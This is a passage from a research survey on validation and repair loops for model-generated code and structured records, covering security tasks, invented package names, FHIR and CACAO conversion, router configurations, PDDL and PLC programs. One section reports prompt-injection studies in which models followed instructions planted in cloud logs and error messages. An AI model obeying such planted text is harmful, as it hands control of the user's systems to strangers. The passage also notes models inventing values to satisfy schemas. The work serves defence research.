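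They compared this with three other kinds of feedback on CWEval, a set of security-sensitive coding tasks, giving GPT-5.4-mini five rounds of each. Hidden tests measured the share of programs that were both correct and secure.

| Source of feedback | Gain by its own verdicts | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that ran, with their results checked | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
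| Model judge reading the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Model-written tests with expected outputs | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The model judge's verdicts improved steadily while the hidden tests showed no progress. The experiment did not include resampling, so part of the 25-point gain might have come from extra attempts, but the other methods had the same number of rounds. The benefit was much smaller on the real projects in SusVibes, where the share of tasks passing the security tests rose by 3 to 5 points and the best average was only 25%.

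The repair loop in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) accepts a repair only if the program still passes every security test it passed before. This prevents the losses that Agyekum and Santos observed, but only for properties that the tests cover.

### Invented package names

Programs rely heavily on packages, which developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that do not exist. The code parses, so a syntax check accepts it, and the problem appears only when someone tries to install the package. Attackers can exploit this by collecting names that models tend to invent and publishing malware under them, because registration is free and neither registry reviews first uploads. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated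 Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models name packages that don't exist, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the earlier study's prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, and the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate similar to the others. All five models invented 104 names in common, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. The models worked without tools, and an agent that looks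 packages up before naming them may do much better.

A registry lookup takes little computation and catches any name that nobody has registered. It can raise false alarms if it checks the name used to import a package instead of the package's own name. For example, Python code imports the package PyYAML as `yaml`. Churilov's earlier figures included such mistakes, and correcting them and an outdated list of packages lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

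Once someone registers an invented package name, the lookup accepts it. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 were in use within about six months, at least one of them for malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Raj and Sahu (2026) found in *Names Can Hurt* that half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The lookup had accepted all of these, but a classifier that used each package's name and registry details caught them.

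Error feedback may increase this risk. If the model is told only that a package does not exist, it can keep guessing until it hits a registered name, whether or not it is the right package. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks names against a list of existing packages as the model writes them, which keeps nonexistent packages out of the code but still allows wrong ones that exist. A list of packages that a person has approved is safer, but it also rejects good packages that nobody has reviewed yet.

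### Untrusted text in error messages

Error messages often quote the material that caused the error. A parser may print the line it could not read, and a test runner may print the program's output. If a stranger wrote that material, adding the error message to the prompt also adds the stranger's text, which may include instructions to the model.

*LogJack* (2026) measured a related problem by planting instructions in cloud logs and asking models to debug from them. Llama 3.3 70B followed the planted instructions in 86.2% of 160 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Scanning the logs beforehand failed because the instructions looked like ordinary log entries. Checking the model's proposed commands worked better because dangerous commands often have recognisable patterns, but it still missed some.

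Honest error messages can mislead newer models more easily than older ones. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, gave five OpenAI models tasks in which a login had expired. The agents had a tool for logging in again, but some messages included advice to run a terminal command, which they could not do. The agents recovered in 45% of trials with that advice, and in 82% when a small model first deleted any sentence with instructions on what to do next. For GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of the five, the rates were 6% and 75%. The filter cost very little, but Xu and Wu tested it only on well-meant advice, and an attacker could word instructions to get past it.

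A stronger defence limits what the model can do after reading the message. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes an agent program that checks each action against a fixed set of permissions and blocks forbidden ones before they run. A loop that only corrects JSON files can be even stricter, because the model needs no access to a terminal or the network. Planted text could still change what the model writes in the file, so the content would need checking too.

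## Case studies of documents and data checked against a schema

Programs usually come with tests, but when a model converts a document or table into a structured record, the only validator is often a schema checker, which has no access to the source. A repair loop with this checker nearly always fixes the record's form. Researchers have measured its effect on the content much less often, and their results depend heavily on how they scored the content.

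### Translating security playbooks

A security playbook sets out the steps for handling an incident, such as a phishing attack, from detection to recovery. Many organisations keep their playbooks as ordinary documents or in one vendor's format. CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a standard from the OASIS consortium, defines a common JSON format so organisations can exchange playbooks and response software can run them. A CACAO playbook contains metadata (such as a name, description and type), variables, agents, the targets they act on, and a workflow of linked steps. The eight step types cover the start and end, single actions, calls to other playbooks, parallel branches, loops and two kinds of conditional branch.

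Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues (2025), in *From Legacy to Standard*, had language models translate existing playbooks into CACAO. They split the job into four subtasks, each with its own prompt:

1. Extract the metadata.
2. List every step, give it an identifier and assign it one of the eight types. This is the workflow skeleton.
3. Fill in each step's attributes, such as its conditions and which step follows on success or failure.
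4. Extract the variables, both for the whole playbook and for single steps.

The prompts could include excerpts from the CACAO schema. For the OpenAI models, the excerpts alone cut syntax errors by about 83%. Asking for the whole playbook in a single prompt tripled the errors.

A schema checker then listed the remaining errors. For up to five rounds, the model received the original playbook, its last translation and the error messages, and tried again. To keep the experiment simple, the loop translated the whole playbook at once instead of splitting the work into the four subtasks.

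The data were 40 playbooks from three vendors, all already in structured formats. The team translated ten of them by hand to use as references. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, which are all old now.

After five rounds, the two OpenAI models had almost no syntax errors left, and Llama had far fewer than before. Akbari Gurabi and colleagues compared workflows using graph edit distance, which is the smallest number of additions, deletions and changes to steps and connections needed to turn one workflow into the other, divided by the total number of steps and connections in both. The distance stayed about the same throughout the loop. Metadata fidelity fell in some settings, by up to about 20% for Llama, 19% for GPT-4o and 15% for GPT-4o-mini. Fidelity also fell moderately for step attributes and variables, mostly with Llama. The researchers judge that the gain in syntax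 generally justifies these losses.

A workflow can be inaccurate even if its distance stays steady. GPT-4o did best, with an average distance of about 0.15. For comparison, dropping one step from a straight chain of five takes two edits (removing the step and one connection) out of a possible 16, a distance of 0.125. The loop could not correct differences like this because a playbook with a missing step can still be valid CACAO.

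### How required fields can produce invented values

Akbari Gurabi and colleagues suggest that pressure to produce complete syntax can lead a model to invent a value where null, the JSON marker for "no value", would be correct. The invented severity in the incident checklist is an example. The mechanism is plausible, but their scores were very unlikely to detect it.

For a text field, the score is 1 − *D*/*L*, where *D* is the number of single-character edits between the output and the reference, and *L* is the length of the longer text. The score is zero whenever either text is empty, so if the reference is blank, a correct blank scores the same as an invented value. For fields with a fixed vocabulary, such as the playbook's type, the score is recall, the share of the reference's entries that also appear in the output. An output that listed every possible type would therefore get full marks.

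If the team's code follows these formulas, the measured drop must come from fields where the reference had a value and the loop changed or removed text that had been closer to that value. Some of those changes may be harmless rewording. Any values the loop invented for fields that should be blank would be additional errors that the scores don't count.

The syntax result is also limited because the team patched the official schemas, partly to fix mismatches with the written standard and partly to ignore fields they did not extract, including agents, targets and commands. Response software cannot act without the commands, so a playbook with no reported errors would still need manual work before it could run. An analyst can also read the error logs and write corrections in plain language, but the paper reports no results for that step.

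A study of medical records shows more directly how a schema can require a false value. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) had three small open models turn 320 constructed clinical scenarios into records with diagnosis codes, procedure codes and drug doses. The validation-repair loop raised schema compliance from 89.0% to 99.0%, and no record became compliant after the second round. Most errors were in notation, such as "BD" for twice daily where the schema required "BID", or "CPT_74140" for the procedure code 74140. A repair loop suits these errors because the content is already right and only the notation has to change.

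But the schema also includes safety flags for allergy checking and drug-interaction screening, and the validator accepts only "true" for them. A model that writes "false" gets an error message, which it can clear only by stating that the check took place. Shen does not report how often this happened.

The schema could also reject a correct value. One of the ten records that still failed gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, a real unit that was not among the five the schema allowed. Failure was the better outcome because any permitted unit would have changed the dose. Shen proposes that people review records that fail every round, while records that pass leave the loop without review. The study did not assess whether any record was clinically correct.

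### What goes missing from medical records

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a widely used standard for exchanging medical records as nested documents with required fields and fixed lists of codes. *Infherno* (2025), an agent that converts clinical notes to FHIR, uses a validation loop to ensure the format is right.

*Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) uses a constraint during generation and a repair stage, and reports the errors that remained in 20 notes its authors checked.

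| Remaining error | Count |
|---|---|
| Item in the note missing from the record | 17 |
| Code not specific enough, or otherwise wrong | 12 |
| Wrong relation between items | 8 |
| Schema violation that repair did not fix | 3 |
| Invented item | 2 |

Only three of the 42 errors were schema violations, and missing items outnumbered invented ones by more than eight to one. The sample is small. According to the paper, a simpler local program replaced the language model when the model's service was unavailable, so the proportions may differ for the full system.

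Omissions are also the more common error in the other direction, when models read FHIR data and write a medication list. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) found that average precision (the share of listed drugs that were right) exceeded average recall (the share of the right drugs that were listed) for every model and every way of presenting the data. The paper also cites a manual evaluation of 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes, which found a 1.47% hallucination rate and a 3.45% omission rate.

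None of these FHIR results includes a separate review by clinicians, but free-text notes have had more clinical checking. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Their companion audit covered 565 notes written by three commercial products from recorded consultations, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong allergy and medication information.

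Two of the three products also invented content. After a telephone consultation, they recorded a physical examination by rewriting what the patient had said as if a doctor had observed it. A note template with a heading for examination findings could encourage invention in the same way as a required field, though the audit does not establish the cause.

Reference records written by people also have gaps. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger collection, missing facts accounted for 56% of the discrepancies. A concise note may leave facts out on purpose, so not all of these omissions are mistakes. But a benchmark that treats such notes as complete would penalise a model for including a true fact that the clinician left out. The ten hand-made CACAO references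 could have similar gaps.

### Errors in copied data

Models can lose or change content even when the source is already structured and they only have to copy it. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (Hoang, ICML 2026) measured this in a travel assistant. The model received a list of flights from a search service, along with a fixed instruction to present it. Hoang tested four methods on 50 queries each, for 200 trials in all. In three of them the model wrote the output itself, each time in a different format, and in the fourth the data bypassed the model.

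The three formats were formatted text, a block of JSON, and JSON under a schema that the provider enforces during generation. In all three, 11–13% of the table cells did not match the source. Wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows appeared without any warning, though some of the abbreviations would not mislead a traveller. Enforcing the schema made no clear difference to the average. It helped with the largest lists, where rows were cut off or the connection dropped in the other two formats, but it took 1.5 times as long.

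A follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), tested whether the damage builds up over a conversation. A real session runs for five to twelve turns, and the model may rewrite the same records in each. The damage depended on the number of rows, not the number of turns, so a developer who tests with three-row examples could miss the problem.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned the log of an industrial shift into a JSON summary for the next crew. The team gave the model the whole log and requested the whole summary in a single prompt. On synthetic logs, every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. Sections were missing or held empty lists, so the next crew might have found no record of events or pending tasks.

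The team caught this with a validator, built alongside the prototype, that checked whether each required section existed and had content. But a repair loop using this validator would have needed a way to tell a dropped section from one with nothing to report. Microsoft's team ran into this problem after redesigning the system.

### Letting ordinary code do the copying

The team began the redesign with a spreadsheet, in which they checked whether each field in the summary already had its value in the log. More than half did, including timestamps, severity levels and the operator's descriptions, and ordinary code now copies those values. The model handles only what needs interpretation, such as which section a log entry belongs in, and must attach the entry's identifier to each answer. The code then builds the record from the original entry and adds the model's decisions. If the model returns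 a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original value and logs the conflict.

This raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47% (7 of 15 test logs). In every failing case, the operator had logged no system conditions during the shift, so the check rejected a section that was correctly empty. A repair loop might have pushed the model to invent an event. Instead, the team had the code write an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing. Compliance rose to 73% and then to 100%.

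The last part of this gain came from explaining blanks, so it does not mean that the system recovered more content. The 100% figure also does not measure whether the model put entries in the right sections, and the team did not test real logs. Still, an explained blank lets a reader distinguish a quiet shift from a software fault, which a bare null does not. None of these studies compared the same schema with and without null, so the size of its effect is unknown.

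Hoang's fourth method takes the same idea further by having the software send the flight data straight to the user's screen, alongside the text the model writes. This guarantees that every field matches the source, and the answer arrives 3.8 times as fast as formatted text. The method only works where the user needs the data unchanged.

Fox and colleagues audited medical notes and found failures in 31.3% of them. Some of these failures were invented identity details and dates, which software could have copied from the patient's record. Excluding them lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%, which gives a rough estimate of how much copying could help.

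Another CACAO project provides the most direct comparison between a model and ordinary code. Zych, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *CCR*, converted 713 operations of eight security products into CACAO commands, which the playbook study had left out. Each product came with a machine-readable description of its operations. Code generated the identifiers and links, and two Claude models wrote the names, commands and parameters. A schema checker accepted 681 outputs on the first attempt and the other 32 after one repair round.

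They then compared each output with the product's description on nine points and ran the same test on a converter that used only fixed rules.

| Measure | Claude, with repair | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the schema | 100% | 100% |
| Source parameters found in the output | 78.6% | 99.8% |
| Output parameters found in the source | 61.8% | 97.1% |
| Average of the nine checks | 91.5% | 99.6% |
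| Operations given a purpose label | 52.7% | 0% |

The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because they copy from the same description that the checks use. Some of the model's departures from that description were deliberate improvements, such as a more exact data type, and a bug in the checker marked 93 web paths as wrong, mostly because their names contained capital letters. But a missing parameter can make a command useless, and the model omitted far more parameters than the rules did. The model had a clear advantage in labelling each operation's purpose with a term from CACAO's vocabulary, which the rules could not do. Zych and colleagues report how many operations received a label, but not how many labels were right.

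The 32 outputs that needed repair averaged 90.7% on the nine checks, compared with 91.5% for the rest. These averages show no sign of the large losses in the playbook study, though they compare different operations rather than the same ones before and after repair. Schema validity was also a poor indicator of stable content. When the team generated 22 operations five times each, all 110 outputs passed the schema, but the scores varied between runs for 12 of the 22 operations.

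Comparing outputs with the source caught problems that schema validation missed. The project accepts an output only if its average score is at least 80%, and 125 of the 713 valid outputs scored lower, although the path bug probably accounts for some of these. An average can also hide serious faults, since an output that lost half its parameters but was otherwise perfect would score 94%. When the team used the outputs to build web requests, 38 failed, some despite acceptable scores. No expert reviewed the results, so Zych and colleagues give none of the outputs the "reviewed" grade on their quality scale.

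### A validator with a dictionary

A repair loop can improve content as well as form if the validator has some information about the content. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, describe a tool for labelling words in texts. One task was to give the dictionary headword for each word in a set of Old English homilies. The validator looked up the model's answer in an Old English dictionary, taking the part of speech into account. If it found no match, it sent back up to 30 similar headwords and prompted the model to choose again. It could also correct small spelling differences itself.

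Accuracy rose in all 13 runs, by a median of 6.5 percentage points. Out of 36,998 answers, the validator's interventions corrected 2,715 wrong answers and spoiled 220 right ones. Automatic spelling corrections fixed 560 answers and spoiled one, so retries fixed 2,155 and spoiled 219, out of 2,855 cases. Retries presumably spoiled right answers when the dictionary listed a word differently from the reference and the model then picked one of the suggested alternatives.

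This result is much better than the one for CACAO metadata, probably because of the type of error. Many wrong headwords were not in the dictionary, so the validator could catch them, and its messages often included the right answer. A playbook's description can be any text, so a schema checker has nothing to compare it with.

Even so, Tichý and colleagues warn that "validator acceptance and linguistic correctness are separate outcomes". The Old English word *þa*, for example, can belong under *se* ("the, that") or *þa* ("then"), depending on the sentence. Both are in the dictionary, so the validator accepts either. Their tool also makes the model repeat the word it is labelling, so that a program can detect an answer about the wrong word. Like Microsoft's identifiers, this confirms which source item the model was answering about, but not that the answer is right.

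### How well models notice missing text

A developer could try to catch omissions by asking a second model to compare the record with its source. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very easy version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems and code changes, and a tenth of the numbers from number sequences. They then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened copy and asked what was missing.

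The experimenters scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing items that a model found with the share of its reported items that were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on code changes. When they inserted foreign lines instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

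Fu and colleagues suggest that models overlook missing lines because attention, the mechanism that relates each part of a text to the others, has nothing to attend to in a gap. Putting a placeholder wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. Placeholders don't help in practice, since anyone who could place them would already know what was missing. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern for records that lack only one item.

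An ordinary file-comparison program would get a perfect score on this test, because the remaining lines are identical in both copies. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and the public leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists 14 models with the same top score, so it doesn't show how well current models do. Current models are probably much better at comparing two nearly identical texts, and an agent can run the comparison program.

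Newer results on harder versions are less encouraging. In the answer-key experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.1 at first looked far more balanced than the smaller models, finding extra entries only about 1.5 times as often as missing ones. But it was more likely to propose additions, even to keys that were already complete. Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models become more willing to add entries but no better at finding the missing ones.

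Reasoning may help judges more than model size does, though Fox and colleagues ran most of their judges without it. When they used a prompt for listing the transcript's facts and checking each one, the complete note ranked above the one with an omission 55% of the time without reasoning, barely better than chance, and 67% of the time with it.

### Counting source items against output items

If the source is structured, a program can check for omissions without a model. In *HySem*, Narayanan and Iyer (2024) converted tables from web pages to JSON, using a loop to correct broken syntax. Common faults in the content included missing rows and shortened cells, such as "123" for "123 (n=25)". To measure the losses, they calculated the share of distinct table cells whose exact text appeared in the JSON. GPT-4o scored 93.4%, their own tuned model 91.1% and an untuned Llama 3 8B 66.3%.

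Narayanan and Iyer also had a model answer questions from the JSON. Llama scored 84.4% on this measure, not far behind GPT-4o's 90.2%. The cell count is stricter, partly because it penalises trivial changes such as a hyphen in place of a dash. It also misses some errors. A cell under the wrong heading still counts as present, and a missing row goes unnoticed if all its values appear elsewhere in the table. Comparing rows by identifier would catch the missing rows. Narayanan and Iyer used the count only to score finished outputs, but a repair loop could send the model the list of missing cells, which is the kind of specific feedback that helps most.

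Prose has no table cells to count, so checking it for omissions starts with extracting a list of facts, which can easily be too long. When Fox and colleagues tried a simple version, it extracted about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no real note includes everything said in a consultation. They got usable results from a pipeline that also removed weak or duplicate facts and graded the rest by importance. It caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact ones. Their single-prompt method had a higher detection rate, but each of the pipeline's flags identifies the missing fact, so a reviewer can check it quickly.

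A physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which system had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. Both of the team's methods failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. For example, an examination finding could be missing from its proper section but still be mentioned in the summary.

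When a field's rules require one item to accompany another, a program can check whether the second is missing. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator for incident-response plans drafted by language models. One of its rules requires a plan to collect forensic evidence before restoring a machine, and the validator inserts this step if it is missing. A similar rule would have put the missing snapshot back into the incident checklist. However, the evidence rule never applied in the paper's test on 200 real incidents. All 466 of the validator's corrections removed actions that lacked the required approval, so the test did not measure how well it restores missing steps.

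## Case studies of engineering files corrected by tools and people

Engineers often have stronger validators than a schema checker. Network engineers can simulate a router, planning researchers can test a plan one action at a time, and control engineers can run a program with artificial sensor readings. These tools can detect errors in behaviour as well as in form. People then deal with errors that the tools cannot detect or that the model cannot fix from the tools' messages.

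### Router configurations

A router's configuration file determines where it sends traffic and which routes it announces to its neighbours. In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to translate a configuration from Cisco's format to Juniper's. They also asked it to configure a star-shaped network of seven routers with a no-transit policy. Under this policy, several internet providers can reach the customer at the centre but cannot reach one another through the customer's network.

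Each job used several checkers in sequence. Batfish, a network analysis tool, checked the syntax first. For the translation job, a tool called Campion then compared the new file with the original. For the network job, a short Python program compared addresses and neighbours with a description of the layout, and Batfish tested each router's rules for handling routes. The order matters because a syntax error or a missing component can hide a subtler fault. Files often went back to the first check because GPT-4 sometimes broke the syntax while fixing a rule, or reintroduced an error it had already fixed.

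Checker output is often cryptic, so the team used a simple script, which they call a humanizer, to turn it into plain sentences. The script filled in names and values in a template for each kind of error. GPT-4 received one message that a certain link has a cost of 1 in the original and 0 in the translation, and another that the original has an import rule for a neighbour and the translation has none. The second message reports an omission, which most validators cannot detect. Campion can because the source is also a configuration file, so it can compare the two files item by item.

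The no-transit job had no source file, and the first attempt failed. The team described the policy for the whole network and, when GPT-4 got it wrong, returned an example packet that broke the policy. GPT-4 alternated between wrong strategies. The team then gave each router its own local rules, which a person had to work out first. An error message could then point to one router and one rule, and this worked much better.

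### The errors that automatic messages did not fix

Mondal and colleagues define leverage as the number of automatic prompts divided by the number of human prompts. The translation took about 20 automatic prompts and 2 human ones, a leverage of 10. The no-transit network took 12 automatic prompts and 2 human ones, a leverage of 6.

In the translation, GPT-4 fixed six of eight kinds of error when it received the automatic message. The table shows the two kinds it did not fix, followed by two from the network.

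| Error | Automatic message | GPT-4's response | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Juniper file passed on routes that the Cisco file held back | An example of the difference | Usually no change | A person told it to add "from bgp" conditions |
| A list matched the wrong range of address lengths | An example of the difference | Sometimes syntax that Juniper does not have | Pointing out the invalid syntax, after which it eventually found a correct form |
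| Commands about neighbours stood outside the block they belong in | A syntax warning with too little detail | No fix | A person's prompt |
| A filter required all of four tags instead of any one | A route that the filter wrongly let through | No fix | A person told it to give each tag its own rule |

The last error was in how the central router filtered routes. The router tags each incoming route by the provider it came from, then should block any route with another provider's tag. GPT-4 listed the four forbidden tags in a single rule, which blocks only routes that have all four. Each route gets one tag, so the filter would have blocked nothing and the whole policy would have failed.

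Leverage is a rough measure of saved effort. It counts every automatic prompt, including those that failed, as work a person would otherwise have done. Ten more useless automatic prompts would have raised the translation's leverage from 10 to 15. The measure also leaves out the time people spent writing the local rules and a set of opening instructions about common mistakes. The number of human prompts per job, which was two in both cases, is probably more informative. Each figure comes from one small job. The team also had to paste the automatic messages into ChatGPT by hand because it had no programmatic access to GPT-4.

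A program made the final check in both jobs. In one, Batfish simulated the finished network to confirm that it followed the policy. The translation ended when Batfish and Campion reported no more problems, but the team had limited the comparison to routing and forwarding, so the tools would not have detected a missing time server, for example.

GPT-4 is now old, and a current model would probably make few of these mistakes. Mondal and colleagues point out that leverage would then fall, because there would be fewer automatic corrections to count. Some later work has moved to small models that run on a company's own machines. In *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca (2025) report that their system is more accurate than their previous one and cuts translation time from 5–7.5 minutes to 1–5 minutes. Of the nine other systems they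 compare it with, only the 2023 router system verifies configurations before deployment, although six try them out on an emulated network. The comparison has no column for human effort, so it does not show whether people now step in less often.

### Planning models in PDDL

People had much more to correct when GPT-4 wrote models for automated planning. A domain model in PDDL lists each action with its effects and the preconditions that must hold before it. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write models for 41 actions from short English descriptions. The actions belonged to three domains: a one-armed household robot, parcel logistics and changing tyres.

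The models contained 59 errors. Three were syntax errors, which the validator in the VAL toolkit can catch. Graduate students who knew PDDL found the other 56, mostly missing or wrong preconditions and effects. For example, GPT-4's action for picking up an object did not require that nothing was stacked on top of it, even though the model already had a way to express this. (The students also counted some minor faults, such as redundant preconditions.)

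Of the 59 errors, 53 were in the household domain, about one for every five parameters and conditions in the corrected model. The other two domains had about one for every 27. Those two domains are standard competition problems, so versions of them may have been in GPT-4's training data, which would make the household result a better guide to new domains.

GPT-4 could also translate the model into English and comments back into PDDL, so that reviewers would not need to read PDDL. A typical comment was "there is a missing effect: the item is no longer pickupable after being mashed." GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors after 59 such comments. One of the three extra comments repeated an earlier one, and the other two dealt with new errors that GPT-4 had introduced. GPT-3.5's own models had over 350 errors. When the researchers gave it GPT-4's errors to correct, it did not fix all of them and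 sometimes added new ones.

If each syntax error took one automatic message, the leverage here was 3 to 59, or about 0.05, compared with 10 for the router translation. Both jobs used the same model, but Campion could compare the translation with a complete source file. The planning validator could only check files against the rules of PDDL, and most of the facts about kitchens and robots had to come from the reviewers.

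Guan and colleagues then used the corrected models to solve 27 household tasks and 21 logistics tasks in three ways.

| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the plan | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes the plan, with up to 8 messages from VAL | 48% | 33% |
| A conventional planner searches for the plan | 95% | 100% |

VAL's messages helped, but GPT-4 often repeated the same plan or introduced new errors. The conventional planner failed only where GPT-4 had mistranslated the user's goal, but it produced some odd plans, such as one that put an unused knife on a toaster. GPT-4 rarely produced such odd plans.

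The comparison has no row for the uncorrected models, so it does not measure how much the 56 corrections improved the plans. The corrections were probably essential for some tasks. With the faulty pick-up action, for example, a planner could tell the robot to pull a plate from under a stack of bowls, and VAL would accept the plan. The advantage of correcting the model is that people do it once per domain, whereas they would have to correct plans for each task.

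### Travel plans checked directly

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested the LLM-Modulo travel planner on 180 requests from an existing benchmark, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400. The system uses critics to check each finished itinerary and has no domain model or conventional planner. One critic checked the format, and the others checked common-sense rules and hard constraints such as the budget. The loop put all their feedback into one prompt and ran for up to ten rounds.

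With critics, GPT-4-Turbo produced a fully valid plan for 20.6% of requests, compared with 4.4% without them. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved from 0% to 5%, but reached only 1.1% with the format critic alone, so most of its gain came from checks on the content.

The experiment did not include resampling, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain. If all the requests had been equally hard, ten independent attempts, each with a 4.4% chance of success, would have solved about 36% of them. Real requests vary in difficulty, which would lower this figure, possibly below 20.6%.

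The critics most often flagged problems with cost, accommodation and details that did not match the travel data. These faults are hard to fix one at a time, because changing the hotel changes the total cost and may affect transport. GPT-4-Turbo's plans went from satisfying 51.9% of hard constraints to only 62.1%, and a plan counts only if it satisfies all of them.

Since the critics apply the benchmark's own rules, a plan they accept should be valid by the benchmark's standard. When the loop fails, as it did for the other 79.4% of requests, it returns a plan and a list of the rules it breaks, which a person could work from. People did little in this study apart from reviewing code. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote its own versions of the critics, and the researchers found that these typically needed only small fixes to match the existing ones.

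### Industrial control programs

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, sturdy computer that runs machinery. It reads its sensors, computes its outputs and sets them many times a second. Engineers often program it in Structured Text, a language that is rare in models' training data.

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) presents an early repair loop for programmable logic controller (PLC) programs. A compiler checks the syntax, the model checker nuXmv checks stated properties, and an engineer can comment at any point. In one example, the language model's program for a small warehouse responded to the start button even if the machine was already holding a part. The version produced after the checks added the missing condition.

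The full system raised the share of programs that compiled from 47% to 72%, and the syntax checker contributed the most. Fine-tuning and a sample program in the prompt also helped, so feedback does not explain the whole gain. Experts who did not know which model had written the code rated its correctness at 2.25 out of 10 for GPT-4 alone and 7.75 for the full system. The higher score still leaves room for faults that the tools missed, probably in part because the language model also translates the requirements into the properties that nuXmv checks. If it misreads a requirement, the program and the property can be wrong in the same way.

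Later systems added more planning and more knowledge of each manufacturer's version of the language. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) reports that one multi-agent successor, using GPT-4o, produced verifiable programs for 68% of easy tasks and 42.3% of medium ones. In *AutoPLC* (2024), over 90% of the generated programs compiled on two commercial platforms, and programs for 78% of 23 tasks passed formal verification. Experts who reviewed the code gave positive feedback.

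Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, reran these systems with seven newer models and added their own system, which reviews the program against a checklist, compiles it and then runs it with artificial sensor readings. The table gives results for GPT-5.5. The first column covers 117 stand-alone tasks, where a program passes if a model checker confirms at least 80% of its required properties. The other two columns cover 65 tasks in which the new code must work inside an existing project.

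| System | Passed the model checker | Compiled in the project | Outputs matching a reference program |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 44.4% | 100% | 54.5% |
| AutoPLC | 79.5% | 98.5% | 61.1% |
| Agents4PLC | 78.6% | 98.5% | 63.6% |
| SemaPLC | 82.1% | 100% | 65.4% |

With a 2026 model, getting programs to compile is close to a solved problem, but getting them to behave correctly is not. The last column is somewhat harsh because it requires exactly equal values at each sampled moment, so a harmless delay could count as an error. It also leaves out alarm outputs, which are some of the most important behaviour.

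Fixing build errors can expose existing mistakes. Tu and colleagues added the checks one at a time with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The share of correct outputs rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, but the share with wrong values also rose, from 2.1% to 24.4%. At first, most outputs were missing or the program did not run, so there was nothing to compare. In the full system, most of the wrong values occurred when a sensor reading had gone past its limit.

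In one SemaPLC task, running the program revealed an error that a compiler could not. A refinery controller should use a setting of 500 when flow is low and 2,500 when a sensor fails, with the sensor fault taking priority. SemaPLC's draft compiled but used the same setting for both cases. A test that simulated low flow returned 2,500 instead of 500, and the agent then corrected the choice of setting. After any edit, the system discards all earlier test results and reruns every check. This is sensible because a model can break old fixes, as GPT-4 repeatedly did in the router study.

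PLC engineers audited the benchmark's 117 stand-alone tasks and found faulty checks in 43 of them. After further review, the team revised 53 tasks, correcting wrong constants, contradictions, properties that were always true and unclear requirements. The model checker also could not decide any of the 174 properties in 32 programs that use timers, and the scoring counts an undecided property as a failure.

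The robot maker KUKA uses a version of SemaPLC, which cuts development time by an average of 45%, according to internal project reports. There was no control group, and the figure does not include the number of faults engineers found afterwards. Engineers still test each program at the plant before it goes into service.

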